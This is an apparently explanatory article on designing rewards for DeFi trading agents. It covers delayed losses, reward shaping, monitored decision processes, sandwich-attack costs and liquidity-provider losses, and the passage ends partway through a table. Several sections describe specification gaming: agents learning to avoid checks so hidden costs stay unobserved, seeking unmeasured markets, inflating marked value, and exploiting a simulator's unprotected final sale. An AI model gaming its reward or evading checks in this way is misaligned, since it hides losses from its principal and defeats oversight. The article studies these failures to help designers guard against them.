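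If an agent has chosen A and B equally often, an accurate network first predicts $2.90, the average of $5 and 80 cents. A deposit in B lowers the prediction to 80 cents, which gives a reward of −$2.10, while a deposit in A gives +$2.10. The rewards therefore differ by the full $4.20 as soon as the agent chooses. If B's collateral becomes worthless in month 3 and the network's inputs show this, the prediction falls by another $100.80 then, 15 months before the write-off.

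Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a grid where an agent could walk to a bomb and try to defuse it. Each step towards the bomb carried a small penalty, and each step away earned a small reward. An agent that had visited the bomb had a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1,000 at the end. They ran each method 100 times and measured how many episodes it needed to reach 90% of the best expected return. RUDDER was fastest at every delay, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially as the delay increased. It also outperformed the other methods on two other small tasks.

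RUDDER's results on 52 Atari games were more modest. Its final average score was higher than a standard method's on 29 games and lower on 23. It improved most on games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that RUDDER has trouble with very long sequences and can produce misleading rewards.

RUDDER learns only from completed episodes, so it can't learn about a loss that truncation has removed. It also needs examples of different outcomes. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) uses a version that starts training its network only after it has encountered at least two different returns. A log containing only Pool B deposits that each earned 12% would never meet that condition.

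Much of the recent work applies the idea to language models. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's written reasoning into segments. Each segment's share of the reward depends on how much it changes the probability the model assigns to the correct answer and a reference solution. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a model trained this way scored 90.8%, compared with 85.0% for a model trained with equal credit for every part. On the 2025 AIME, it scored slightly lower than the equal-credit model, 58.3% against 60.0%. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. The method also needs a known solution, which is rarely available for trading decisions.

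*Beyond Temporal Proximity* uses a graph of which events explain which others, and moves each reward to the events that explain it without changing the total reward. If the agent then applies a discount factor, it discounts each reward from its new position. A loss moved from month 18 to the deposit therefore keeps its full weight, if the graph identifies the right cause.

It can be hard to check whether a decision caused a later loss. Zhang shows that a text log may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt, because something missing from the log could have affected both the action and the result. A designer can get stronger evidence by returning to the same state in a simulator or on a copy of a blockchain, trying another action and comparing the outcomes. However, testing on a copy can't show how other traders would have responded.

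### Potential-based shaping

A designer who already has an estimate of the loss can warn the agent early without training a network to predict it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. They give each state a number called its potential, Φ, and add this term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is again the discount factor:

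F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward preserves the best policy. The designer gives each state a score, and the term is the discounted score of the next state minus the score of the current one. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other change could alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the problem.

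For Pool B, let the potential be minus the expected outstanding loss. It is zero before the deposit, −$11.20 while the loans are outstanding, and zero again once borrowers have repaid or the pool has written off the debt. With no discounting, the average rewards are:

| Event | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit in B | $0 | −$11.20 | −$11.20 |
| Interest in the first year | $12.00 | $0 | $12.00 |
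| Repayment or write-off in month 18 | −$11.20 | +$11.20 | $0 |
| Total | $0.80 | $0 | $0.80 |

Shaping can speed up learning because the agent gets the penalty when it makes the deposit. The reward in month 18 now averages zero, so an initial estimate of zero for that step is already correct. B's total is still 80 cents, and A is still the better choice.

Shaping can't restore a loss that the reward omits. If the reward omits the write-off, the original reward in month 18 is zero, but the shaping term still pays $11.20 that month, so B's total rises to $12. The agent might avoid B at first, but it would return to B once it learned about this refund.

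Shaping can't undo discounting either. At a discount factor of 0.99, the deposit brings a shaping penalty of $11.09, and the agent gets back 11 cents at each step while the loans are outstanding. After 1,000 steps, the discounted refunds have cancelled almost the entire penalty.

The refund comes sooner if the episode ends early. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the total for an episode of H steps as

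shaped return = original return + γᴴΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the episode stops at month 12 and the final potential is still −$11.20, B's total is $12 − $11.20 = $0.80. The total still includes the penalty, but the best policy under the shaped reward may no longer be the best under the original reward. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of an agent that can end an episode in one of two states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, the shaped returns are 1,000 and 110, so the agent chooses the state that gives no reward.

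The standard rule is therefore to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that designers must do this explicitly if the agent learns its potential from data. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses this rule to train a conversational agent, whose last turn earns the final reward minus the credit already given.

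For Pool B, setting the final potential to zero makes the shaping term at month 12 +$11.20, which cancels the earlier deduction for the liability and raises B's total to $12. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a similar effect in a simulated office, where an agent gets a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration because breaking it ends the episode. Setting the final potential to zero preserves the best policy for the truncated reward, but Pool B's truncated reward is itself wrong.

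### Longer episodes, earlier charges and final valuations

A designer can correct the truncated reward by lengthening the episode, deducting the liability from the reward when the agent takes it on, or adding the value of what the agent still holds to the final reward. The table shows B's apparent average return, without discounting, with and without write-offs in the simulator.

| Method | With write-offs | Without write-offs |
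|---|---|---|
| 12-month episode | $12 | $12 |
| 12-month episode with shaping and zero final potential | $12 | $12 |
| 18-month episode | $0.80 | $12 |
| 12-month episode with a charge at deposit | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 12-month episode with the deposit valued at an informed buyer's price | $0.80 | $0.80 |

Using longer episodes doesn't require an estimate of p, but it works only if the data contain the losses and the discount factor is close to 1. Like deferred pay, it delays evaluation until more of the results are known. It also leaves fewer separate episodes to learn from. Six years of records can provide 24 non-overlapping three-month episodes, but only four 18-month episodes.

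Charging $11.20 at the deposit corrects for all three mechanisms if the estimate of p is right and the reward doesn't subtract the loss again later. The charge should also change with new information. If news in month 3 raises the chance of a write-off to 30%, the reward should subtract another $22.40 from an agent that could withdraw but stays.

This charge resembles the provision a bank sets aside for bad loans, which it can release once the borrower repays. Shaping with a final potential of zero reverses the charge when the episode ends, even though the agent's trades could still lose money.

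Valuing the final position works if the price used is what a sale would bring. At month 12, a buyer who knew the risk and cared only about the average payoff would pay 0.9 × $112 = $100.80 for the deposit in B. That price already includes the expected write-off, so subtracting a separate charge would count the loss twice.

A position's marked value, meaning the latest quoted price times the amount held, can be much higher than what selling it would bring. Suppose an automated market maker holds 400,000 tokens and $400,000, and keeps the product of the two reserves constant. Ignoring fees, an agent that spends $100,000 receives 80,000 tokens and pushes the quoted price from $1 to $1.56. The tokens now have a marked value of $125,000, but selling them would bring back only $100,000. An agent rewarded on marked value could therefore be rewarded for a 25% gain in each episode by buying a thinly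 traded token before the end.

Assuming an immediate sale can undervalue a position that the agent would keep holding. If the agent owned 100,000 tokens and the same pool still had its original reserves, selling everything at once would bring $80,000. Selling a tenth at a time would bring about $97,600 if other traders restored the price between sales. The designer should assume a selling period that the principal could wait through.

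Sometimes there is no usable price. In March 2026, someone borrowed $9.07 million against improperly created units of USR, a stablecoin issued by Resolv. *When the Peg Breaks* found no pool with a valid USR price on September 10, almost six months later. Resolv's settlement offered $1 for each unit held before the incident and 50 cents for each unit acquired afterwards. A simulator would need to record when the agent bought its USR, because a final holding of 1,000 units could be worth $1,000 or $500 depending on the purchase date.

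## What can an agent learn about a cost it never sees?

A delayed loss eventually appears in the accounts, but some costs never do. When a sandwich attack left a trader with 991 tokens instead of 1,000, a reward based on quoted prices did not include the shortfall. Longer episodes and better credit assignment can't fix this, because the data contain no penalty to trace back to the decision.

An unrecorded cost is easy to confuse with a cost of zero. Pool B has no exploit in most years, so the loss from exploits in those years is zero. Researchers call such rewards sparse, which means that informative values are rare but the agent sees every one. The trader did lose the nine tokens, but the log doesn't show the loss. An agent that waits long enough will see an exploit, but it can repeat the swap forever without seeing what the attacks cost.

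### The monitored decision process

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model this situation by adding a monitor, a separate process that decides whether the agent sees each reward. Every step works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state of the environment and the state of the monitor.
2. It picks an environment action, such as a swap, and a monitor action, such as paying for an analysis of that swap.
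3. The environment generates a reward, e, whether or not the agent sees it.
4. The monitor shows the agent either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved". It also gives a reward of its own, m, which is negative if monitoring costs money.

The agent's goal is to maximize the expected value of

(e₀ + m₀) + γ(e₁ + m₁) + γ²(e₂ + m₂) + …

This sum includes every environment reward, whether or not the agent sees it. Paying for an analysis changes what the agent knows about a swap, but not how much the swap earns or loses.

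Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The spill is as bad as if the owner had seen it. A designer could treat the owner's later complaint as a delayed penalty, but the water may dry before the owner gets home, or the robot may learn to spill it where the owner won't notice.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler problem, in which the agent can pay a fee to see any reward. The paper points out that calculating the exact value of this information is intractable even when the agent only chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options. The newer model also covers requests that fail, fees that vary, and monitors that the agent has to switch on first.

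### Scoring what is seen and scoring what is true

Suppose a risky trade earns 2 and carries a hidden cost of 3. A safe trade earns 1 and has no hidden cost. Checking either trade costs 1 and reveals any hidden cost.

| Choice | Observed score | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Risky trade, unchecked | 2 | −1 |
| Risky trade, checked | −2 | −2 |
| Safe trade, unchecked | 1 | 1 |
| Safe trade, checked | 0 | 0 |

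An agent trained on the observed score learns to take the risky trade and avoid checking. It scores 2 while the principal loses 1. This is specification gaming, and more training only makes the agent avoid checks more reliably. The same score would also reward an agent that moved to markets where nobody measures the hidden cost, or one that failed to save the quoted prices needed to calculate slippage.

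An agent that maximizes true return checks the risky trade while it is learning, finds that the trade loses 1, and from then on takes the safe trade without checking. In the end neither agent checks, so a principal can't tell them apart by counting checks.

A designer can choose the observed score by accident, for example by using software that treats blank costs as zero. A principal who picks the agent with the highest reported profit makes the same mistake.

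Paying to check for a hidden cost is worthwhile only if the agent can use the answer often enough. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risky trade always carries the hidden cost of 3, and otherwise it never does. An agent that always takes the safe trade earns n from n trades. An agent that starts by checking the risky trade loses 0.5 on average on that trade, because it earns 2 but loses an average of 1.5 to the hidden cost and pays 1 for the check. On each later trade, it earns 2 from the risky trade if it found no hidden cost, or 1 from the safe trade if it found one, an average of 1.5. Its average total is therefore 1.5n − 2, which is more than n if the agent makes more than four trades. Real cases are harder because hidden costs vary and one check is rarely enough to show which trade is better.

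### What to put in place of a missing reward

The simplest substitute for an unseen reward is zero. Parisi and colleagues show how this can fail, using an example in which an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10, and moving back gives 2. Moving from B to C gives −1, and moving back gives 1. Monitoring carries no penalty. The best plan is to go back and forth between B and C, for a total of zero. An agent that counts unseen rewards as zero will instead go back and forth between A and B, and ask for monitoring only when moving from A to B. It will count a total reward of 2 for each round trip, when the true total is −8.

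Five learning methods were then compared on a grid of nine cells, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.2 for each step of monitoring. The "simple" grid had no hazards, and the "penalty" grid had cells with a penalty of 10. The "button" grid had the same hazards, but the agent could turn monitoring on or off only by going to a button and pressing it. Each method gave the same result in all 100 runs.

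| Treatment of unseen rewards | Grids solved | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | None | Crosses penalty cells while unmonitored |
| Skip the update | None | Always pays for monitoring, or moves at random when the monitor is off |
| Learn environment and monitor values separately, then maximize the sum | Simple, penalty | Walks into a wall where the two values conflict |
| Learn them separately, but choose the environment action first | Simple, penalty | Never goes to switch the monitor off |
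| Predict them from past observations | All three | None |

The successful method keeps a running average of the rewards it has observed for each environment state and action, and uses that average whenever the monitor hides the reward. The average doesn't depend on whether the monitor is on. After checking the risky trade once, the agent would record −1 and keep using that value whenever it made the same trade unchecked.

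Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the agent can get from any situation to any other. Every environment reward must also be visible in at least some circumstances, and the monitor must show either the true reward or nothing. Hidden rewards still slow learning. When the rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast.

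### Why an optimistic agent may never check

Many algorithms explore by optimism, which means they give every untried action a high estimated value so that the agent tries it. A disappointing reward then lowers the estimate. This fails if the agent never sees the reward. Suppose an agent starts with an estimate of 10 for both trades in the earlier example. If it doesn't check a trade, it sees no reward, so its estimate for that trade stays at 10. The agent knows that checking costs 1, so it never checks.

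*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor to illustrate the problem. A small coin lies near the agent and a large coin lies at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value, so it keeps taking the nearer one and learns nothing from doing so.

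Their remedy is to separate exploration from the estimated rewards. The algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, including monitor actions, and makes the least-tried combination its next target. It then calculates

log(steps so far) / (number of times the agent has tried the target)

If this ratio is above a set threshold, the agent heads for the target. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. Because the logarithm grows slowly, the number of tries required only doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, so the agent spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. It learns a quick route to each target from a separate signal, which the monitor can't hide. The signal equals 1 when the agent reaches the target and 0 otherwise.

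Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling tested the method on several grids with five kinds of monitor. One hid rewards at random, while another required a correct sequence of penalized actions before it showed any rewards. Across 100 runs of each test, only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs on every grid with every monitor. Optimism worked very well when the agent saw all rewards and the grid was predictable, but it failed even with the monitor that hid positive and negative rewards half the time.

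A method that tries every available trade is a poor fit for live trading because it will make the worst ones too. A designer could run it in a simulator, but the simulator would have to include attackers who react to the agent's trades.

### Rewards that nobody can observe

Some costs may stay hidden whatever the agent does. Two markets that differ only in such a cost look identical to the agent. If their best policies differ, no algorithm is guaranteed to find the best one for the market it is in. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues therefore aim for the policy that does best if every reward that can never be observed has its lowest possible value (*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, 2025).

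In one thought experiment, an agent has three options. One leads to a snake and another to gold bars. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. A policy that optimizes for the worst case takes the gold and misses the treasure if the third option led to it.

An agent that assumed the worst about unseen rewards from the start might never discover the ones it could have observed with some effort. The algorithm therefore has the agent spend some episodes trying to observe rewards it has never seen. In the rest, the agent maximizes its return while assuming the worst about any reward still unseen. In the experiments, the number of observation episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so their share shrinks over time.

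Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is close to the best worst-case policy on all but a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If the monitor works one time in twenty, the limit is 20 times higher than if it always works. They also show that no algorithm can essentially improve on this dependence on ρ.

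The algorithm outperformed the earlier directed-exploration method on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the other five. It also found the best policy under a worst-case assumption about hidden rewards, on a grid where the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. An agent told in advance how that monitor worked needed about 30% fewer steps. But the permanently hidden cells in this grid had the lowest possible reward, −10, so the test could not measure how much reward the agent loses by being cautious when hidden rewards are better than it assumes.

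The amount an agent gives up by planning for the worst case depends on the range of hidden costs the designer allows. If the risky trade's hidden cost could be anything from 0 to 3, the agent takes the safe trade, and it gives up 1 per trade if the true cost is 0. If the designer can show that the hidden cost is never above 0.5, the risky trade earns at least 1.5, which is more than the safe trade's 1, so the agent takes it.

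The slippage tolerance on a swap limits how far the trade can fall short of the quote. With a tolerance of 1% on a $1,000 swap, the trader can end up at most $10 short. An agent that assumes the worst case would accept a trade that should earn $12 at the quoted price and refuse one that should earn $8.

A lending pool has no comparable limit, since the worst possible outcome is a total loss. An agent that had never seen a result from either pool would refuse even Pool A. But the algorithm drops its worst-case assumption about an action after observing the action's reward once. One year without losses in Pool B would replace the assumed total loss with an observed gain of 12%. This kind of pessimism protects against actions whose rewards the agent has never seen, but not against rare losses from actions whose rewards it has seen.

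### Generalizing from measured costs

The methods described so far keep a separate entry for each state and action, so measuring the cost of one swap gives the agent no information about the cost of a slightly larger one. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) used neural networks to predict unseen rewards from similar cases. They tested this on a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. A table for this task would need more than 10²¹ states.

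When the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room, it still learned to water the plants on both sides. The network's average squared error was almost the same on both sides (a ratio of 1.004). This problem is unsolvable by the standard of the table-based methods, since the agent never observes half of the rewards. The network solved it because plants on the right worked like plants on the left.

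Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one reduced the reward by 1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though they looked different in its input data. The ratio of the unmonitored error to the monitored error rose to more than two billion, mostly because the monitored error was tiny. The more practical problem is that the robot could not detect the mistake from the rewards it observed.

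A trading agent could make the same mistake when it moves between blockchains. Sandwich attacks are common on Solana, but Heimbach and colleagues found none on Arbitrum. A model that learned hidden costs on Arbitrum would predict no sandwich losses on Solana.

One safeguard is to train many networks and see where they disagree. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks and built cautious policies by repeatedly sampling ten of them and optimizing for the average of the worst five, or for the worst one alone. The ordinary policy watered one type of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, with wide variation between runs. The cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants more often than the ordinary policy did. This method gives no warning when the networks agree on a wrong prediction. If they all learned from the same measurements on Arbitrum,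 they might all predict zero for Solana.

### Estimating a sandwich loss

A sandwich loss is the difference between what the trader received and what the same trade would have returned without the attack. The ledger records the 991 tokens the trader received, but the trade without the attack never happened, so a monitor can't look up the loss.

An analyst can estimate the cost of an attack on a swap by replaying the swap on a copy of the blockchain without the attacker's trades. If the trader expected 1,000 tokens but received 991, and the replay gives 996, the attack cost five tokens. The other four missing tokens have a different cause, such as the swap's own effect on the price. The analyst has to assume that everyone else would have traded the same way. The analyst also has to identify the attacker's trades and their target, which isn't always possible.

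A monitor based on such estimates violates the condition that it show either the true reward or nothing. Random errors do little harm because they cancel out in a running average, but systematic errors remain. If a detector misses half of the attacks and records their cost as zero, the agent will estimate the cost at roughly half its true value. Recording uncertain cases as unobserved would be better, although the measured cases may then differ from the unobserved ones.

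If the reward uses the real wallet balance, the agent can learn what attacks cost without identifying any of them. It can randomly assign similar swaps to two routes, one that hides pending trades and one that doesn't, and compare the average amounts received. If the results have a standard deviation of 0.5% and attacks cost 0.1% on average, the agent needs nearly 200 swaps on each route before the 95% margin of error on the difference falls to 0.1%.

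### Checking trades at random

If checks are expensive, the principal can check a random sample of trades and keep the agent from choosing which ones. But the reward has to account for hidden costs in the unchecked trades too. Suppose the principal pays to check 10% of trades. If the reward subtracts the hidden cost of 3 only when a check finds it, the risky trade earns an average reward of 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7, which is still more than the safe trade earns.

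If a risky trade earns 2 but has a hidden cost of 3, and one trade in ten is checked at random, subtracting only the discovered costs gives an average reward of 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7, so the trade looks profitable. Dividing each discovered cost by the chance of a check corrects this, as in importance sampling. The reward then subtracts 3/0.1 = 30 after each check, and the trade averages 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1, its true return. The rewards become noisy, because nine trades in ten score 2 and the tenth scores −28. Subtracting the average measured cost from every trade of the same kind is less noisy, but requires deciding which trades are similar.

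Both corrections fail if the agent can predict or influence the checks. If it learns that the principal never checks trades on weekends, it can make risky trades then, and no finite weight can correct for trades that have no chance of being checked.

### When the agent's own ledger is wrong

Monitored decision processes assume that only rewards are hidden and that the agent knows its current state, including what it owns. A trading agent with a wrong record of its holdings does not know its state. It may keep buying a stock because its records show that it owns none, and a reward calculated from those records will be wrong too.

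*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on traders built on language models. Each began with $5,000 and traded about 100 US stocks in a simulation of one past month. The "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and steps, while the "procedural" agent followed a fixed sequence.

| Agent | Error in its records | Return with correct records | Return with wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|
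| Adaptive | Past trades | 7.81% | 1.88% |
| Procedural | Past trades | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Adaptive | Current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% |
| Procedural | Current holdings | 0.91% | −61.02% |

The procedural agent's 61% loss came from positions that averaged about 6.5 times its capital. The adaptive agent earned more with wrong holdings than with correct ones, so a principal who looked only at profit would have seen an improvement. But the agent also took more risk, as its largest position rose from 39% of the portfolio to 63% in a month when the market went up.

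The simulation covered a single month and left out fees and slippage, so the gap between the returns matters more than their exact values. An agent can also lose track of its holdings even when its records are correct. In another test by Yan and colleagues, which used false market data, an agent sold all its Apple shares and made the next day's decision as if it still held nine of them.

Yan and colleagues recommend verifying an agent's state and checking that its components agree with each other. For a DeFi agent, software can read the wallet's balances from the public ledger before each order, and the reward should use those balances too. Position limits also need to be enforced independently of the agent, but Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that none of the seven trading-agent code bases they examined enforced them outside the language model. A limit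 that relies on the agent's own record of its holdings would not have stopped the procedural agent, because that record was wrong.

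## How should fees, slippage and front-running be counted?

Automated market makers set their prices by public formulas, so a designer can calculate most of the cost of a swap in advance, even though the agent may never see what a sandwich attack cost it. The designer can use the same formulas to find the trade size at which an attack becomes profitable.

### The constant-product formula

Take a pool that holds 1,000 ETH, the currency of Ethereum, and 2,000,000 USDC, a stablecoin worth about a dollar. Its quoted price is the ratio of the two reserves, 2,000 USDC per ETH. The most common kind of automated market maker keeps the product of its reserves constant, apart from fees. When a trader sells q ETH, the pool sets aside a fraction f as the trading fee and pays out the amount of USDC, d, that satisfies

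(x + (1 − f)q) × (y − d) = x × y

Here x and y are the ETH and USDC reserves before the trade. Solving for d gives

d = y(1 − f)q / (x + (1 − f)q)

With a fee of 0.3%, an agent that sells 10 ETH has 9.97 ETH left to trade after the fee, so it receives

d = 2,000,000 × 9.97 / 1,009.97 ≈ 19,743 USDC

At the quoted price, the agent would get 20,000 USDC, but it actually gets 257 less. About 198 of that is slippage, which the agent would pay even without a fee, and the other 59 is the fee. The agent also pays for gas.

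| ETH sold | Value at the quoted price | USDC received | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,992 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 19,743 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 200,000 | 181,322 | 9.3% |

The fee grows in proportion to the size of the trade, but slippage in dollars grows roughly with the square of the size. Ten separate sales of 1 ETH would bring 19,920 USDC if other traders restored the price after each one, 177 more than a single sale of 10 ETH. The agent would pay for nine extra transactions, so splitting the sale is worthwhile only if gas costs less than about $20 per transaction.

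A reward based on the USDC the agent receives, minus gas, counts each of these costs once. Subtracting the 257 USDC again would count slippage and the fee twice. A reward based on the quoted price can make a losing trade look profitable. If the agent buys 10 ETH elsewhere for 1% less than the pool's quoted price and sells them to the pool, it gains $200 at quoted prices but actually loses $57 before gas. The reward should also subtract gas for failed transactions, or the agent has no reason to avoid orders that are likely to fail.

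### When a sandwich attack pays

A bot that sandwiches the 10 ETH sale pays the 0.3% fee on both of its own trades, about 0.6% in total. A sale of q ETH lowers the pool's price by a fraction of roughly 2q/x, so the attack can cover the bot's fees only if q/x is larger than f. Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer (2023), in *The Potential of Self-Regulation for Front-Running Prevention on Decentralized Exchanges*, derive the exact condition for a bot that starts by selling a ETH:

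q > f × (x + (1 − f)a) / (1 − f)²

For a very small attack on this pool, the threshold is 3.02 ETH. No sandwich attack on a 3 ETH sale can make money, even with free gas, while the 10 ETH sale is well above the threshold. In a pool ten times as deep, the threshold would be ten times as high.

If the agent's slippage tolerance is 1%, the largest possible attack works like this:

1. The bot sells 5.07 ETH and receives 10,060 USDC.
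2. The agent sells its 10 ETH and receives 19,546 USDC, the least it will accept.
3. The bot spends its 10,060 USDC and gets back 5.14 ETH.

The agent loses $197 compared with an undisturbed sale. The bot gains 0.07 ETH, or about $140, and the other $57 stays in the pool. The attack is therefore profitable if gas for the bot's two transactions costs less than $140. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the bot could make only about $14, and moderately expensive gas would make the attack unprofitable.

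Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer find that in realistic markets the slippage tolerance is what limits the size of an attack. A trader who expects an attack on every trade can treat the tolerance, s, as an extra fee, which raises the total fee from f to f + s − fs, or about 1.3% here.

A very low slippage tolerance can also cost the trader money. With a tolerance of zero, the simplest defence in *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020), the trade fails if anyone moves the price against it first, and the trader still pays gas. Heimbach and Wattenhofer argue in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (2022) that no constant tolerance can suit all trade sizes and pools. Their algorithm sets the tolerance for each trade, and it outperformed the constant suggested by Uniswap, a large automated market maker, in every test.

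A real wallet balance already reflects losses to attackers, but a simulator has to subtract them, and the right amount depends on how often attacks happen. If bots attack one in ten of these 10 ETH sales, the average cost is about $20 a sale, not $197. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* found that on rollups where pending trades are private, most of the patterns that simple detection rules flagged were false positives, so a charge based on such rules would be too high there.

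Real attackers also make mistakes, especially when they can't see the trade directly. Heimbach and colleagues found that about 8% of attacks on privately submitted Ethereum trades failed to make money even before gas, compared with about 1% of attacks on public ones. Gas and other fees took 59% of the gross profit from the private attacks, but only 10% on Solana. On Base, a rollup, some attackers didn't need to see pending trades because their victims behaved so predictably. An agent that makes the same purchase every hour could be attacked this way even if it hides its orders. Some victims don't adapt. *Sandwiched and Silent* reports that one address suffered 28 attacks on its private trades within two months.

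### An experiment with one unprotected sale

An agent could learn the attack threshold by trial and error instead of calculating it. *Empirical Limits of Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning versus Gas-Aware Routing* (Gautam B., 2026) tested this in a simulator with reserves taken from a real ETH–USDC pool on Uniswap. The agent had to sell a stock of tokens over 20 blocks, the batches in which a blockchain processes transactions. In each block it observed its remaining stock, the time left, the pool's reserve and the cost of gas, then chose what share of that stock to sell. Its reward was the amount of USDC it received. A simulated bot attacked whenever the most profitable sandwich would earn more than its gas cost.

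Gautam trained agents at five values of λ, the weight on a CVaR penalty, which lowers the score according to the average loss in the worst outcomes. Each value had five training runs of a million steps.

An early version of the simulator sold any tokens an agent still had at the end all at once, without checking for an attack. The agents learned to postpone trading until that final sale. The reward formula was sound, since it counted exactly what the agent received, but the final sale brought in far more than it would have in a market with attackers.

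Gautam then rescored the same trained agents in a simulator where bots could also attack the final sale. The stock for sale in this test was 20% of the pool's depth.

| CVaR weight, λ | Mean return with the flaw (USDC) | Same agents, flaw fixed (USDC) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167,757 | 46,845 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 159,229 | 51,095 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 167,900 | 52,795 | 69% |
| 1 | 168,359 | 37,387 | 78% |
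| 3 | 168,406 | 19,792 | 88% |

Agents without a CVaR penalty also exploited the flaw, so the penalty didn't create the problem. The two heaviest penalties had the two largest drops, though the drop did not grow steadily with the weight. Gautam attributes this to the protected final sale, which had a low variance as well as a high average. Selling over several blocks exposed agents to changing gas costs and the attacks that followed from them, a risk the final sale avoided. A penalty on bad outcomes therefore gave agents another reason to wait. At the heaviest weight, the standard deviation across the five runs was just 22 USDC, which a designer could easily have mistaken for reliability.

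After a one-line fix to the simulator, Gautam retrained all 25 agents from scratch, this time with a stock equal to 10% of the pool's depth. A second set of agents were also given the gas costs of the last three blocks and trained with more volatile gas prices. The main comparison was with a simple rule based on the exact conditions under which the bot would attack. In every block, the rule sold as much as possible without triggering an attack at the current gas price.

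| Strategy | Mean return (USDC) |
|---|---|
| Sell everything at once | 82 |
| Best trained agent with a CVaR penalty | 34,646 |
| Sell equal amounts in every block | 37,847 |
| Best trained agent without a penalty | 46,542 |
| Rule that knows the attack threshold | 58,786 |

The best agent reached 79% of the rule's return. Every positive CVaR weight lowered the mean by roughly 11,000 to 22,000 USDC and made the agents do worse than selling equal amounts in every block. Gautam saw no improvement in risk that made up for this.

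A network about 16 times as large didn't help, reaching only 71% of the rule's return. This is probably because the return changes abruptly at the threshold, where a sale just below it is safe and a slightly larger one triggers an attack. Neural networks tend to learn a smooth curve instead, while the rule calculates the exact threshold from the formula and the gas price.

The simulator's gas prices were far more volatile than real ones. Gautam measured a volatility of 0.045 for the random changes in the logarithm of Ethereum's base fee, but used 0.5 or 1.5 in the experiments, about 11 or 33 times as much. At the measured value, gas costs varied too little to change whether a bot would attack a trade of this size. The rule's advantage over equal sales might therefore be much smaller in a real market. The simulated bot was also perfectly rational. Gautam expects the gap between the rule and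 a trained agent to narrow against attackers who make mistakes.

The 82 USDC from selling everything at once is unrealistic too. The condition for an attack doesn't include a slippage tolerance, so the bot could push the price down almost without limit. A real order with a 1% tolerance would fail before the price fell that far. These simplifications affect the size of the returns, but not the finding that the agents exploited the unprotected sale.

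### Why fee income misleads a liquidity supplier

An agent that supplies liquidity earns trading fees on every swap, but it loses money whenever the pool's price lags behind the market. Fees are a tempting reward because they are frequent and easy to measure, but they don't include those losses.

If ETH rises from $2,000 to $2,200 on other exchanges, the example pool's price stays at $2,000 until someone trades with the pool. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, buy ETH from the pool until its price reaches $2,200. Before fees, they pay about $97,600 for 46.5 ETH that they can sell elsewhere for about $102,400. The pool's suppliers lose the difference, about $4,800.

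*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) calls this cost loss-versus-rebalancing (LVR). LVR is the amount by which the pool falls behind an imaginary portfolio that always holds the same amount of ETH as the pool but makes every trade at the outside market price.

The loss from a small price change is roughly

½ × ETH sold × price change

The factor of one half is there because the pool sells at an average price about halfway between the old price and the new one. The amount of ETH it sells is itself roughly proportional to the price change, so the loss grows with the square of the change. For a constant-product pool, this gives a simple average:

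LVR per day = (σ²/8) × value of the pool

Here σ is the daily volatility of the price. At a volatility of 5%, the pool loses about 0.031% of its value a day, or $1,250 for the $4 million pool in the example.

The table compares fees with LVR on two days, with made-up trading volumes.

| | Calm day | Volatile day |
|---|---|---|
| Daily volatility | 5% | 10% |
| Trading volume | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
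| Fee income at 0.3% | $1,500 | $4,500 |
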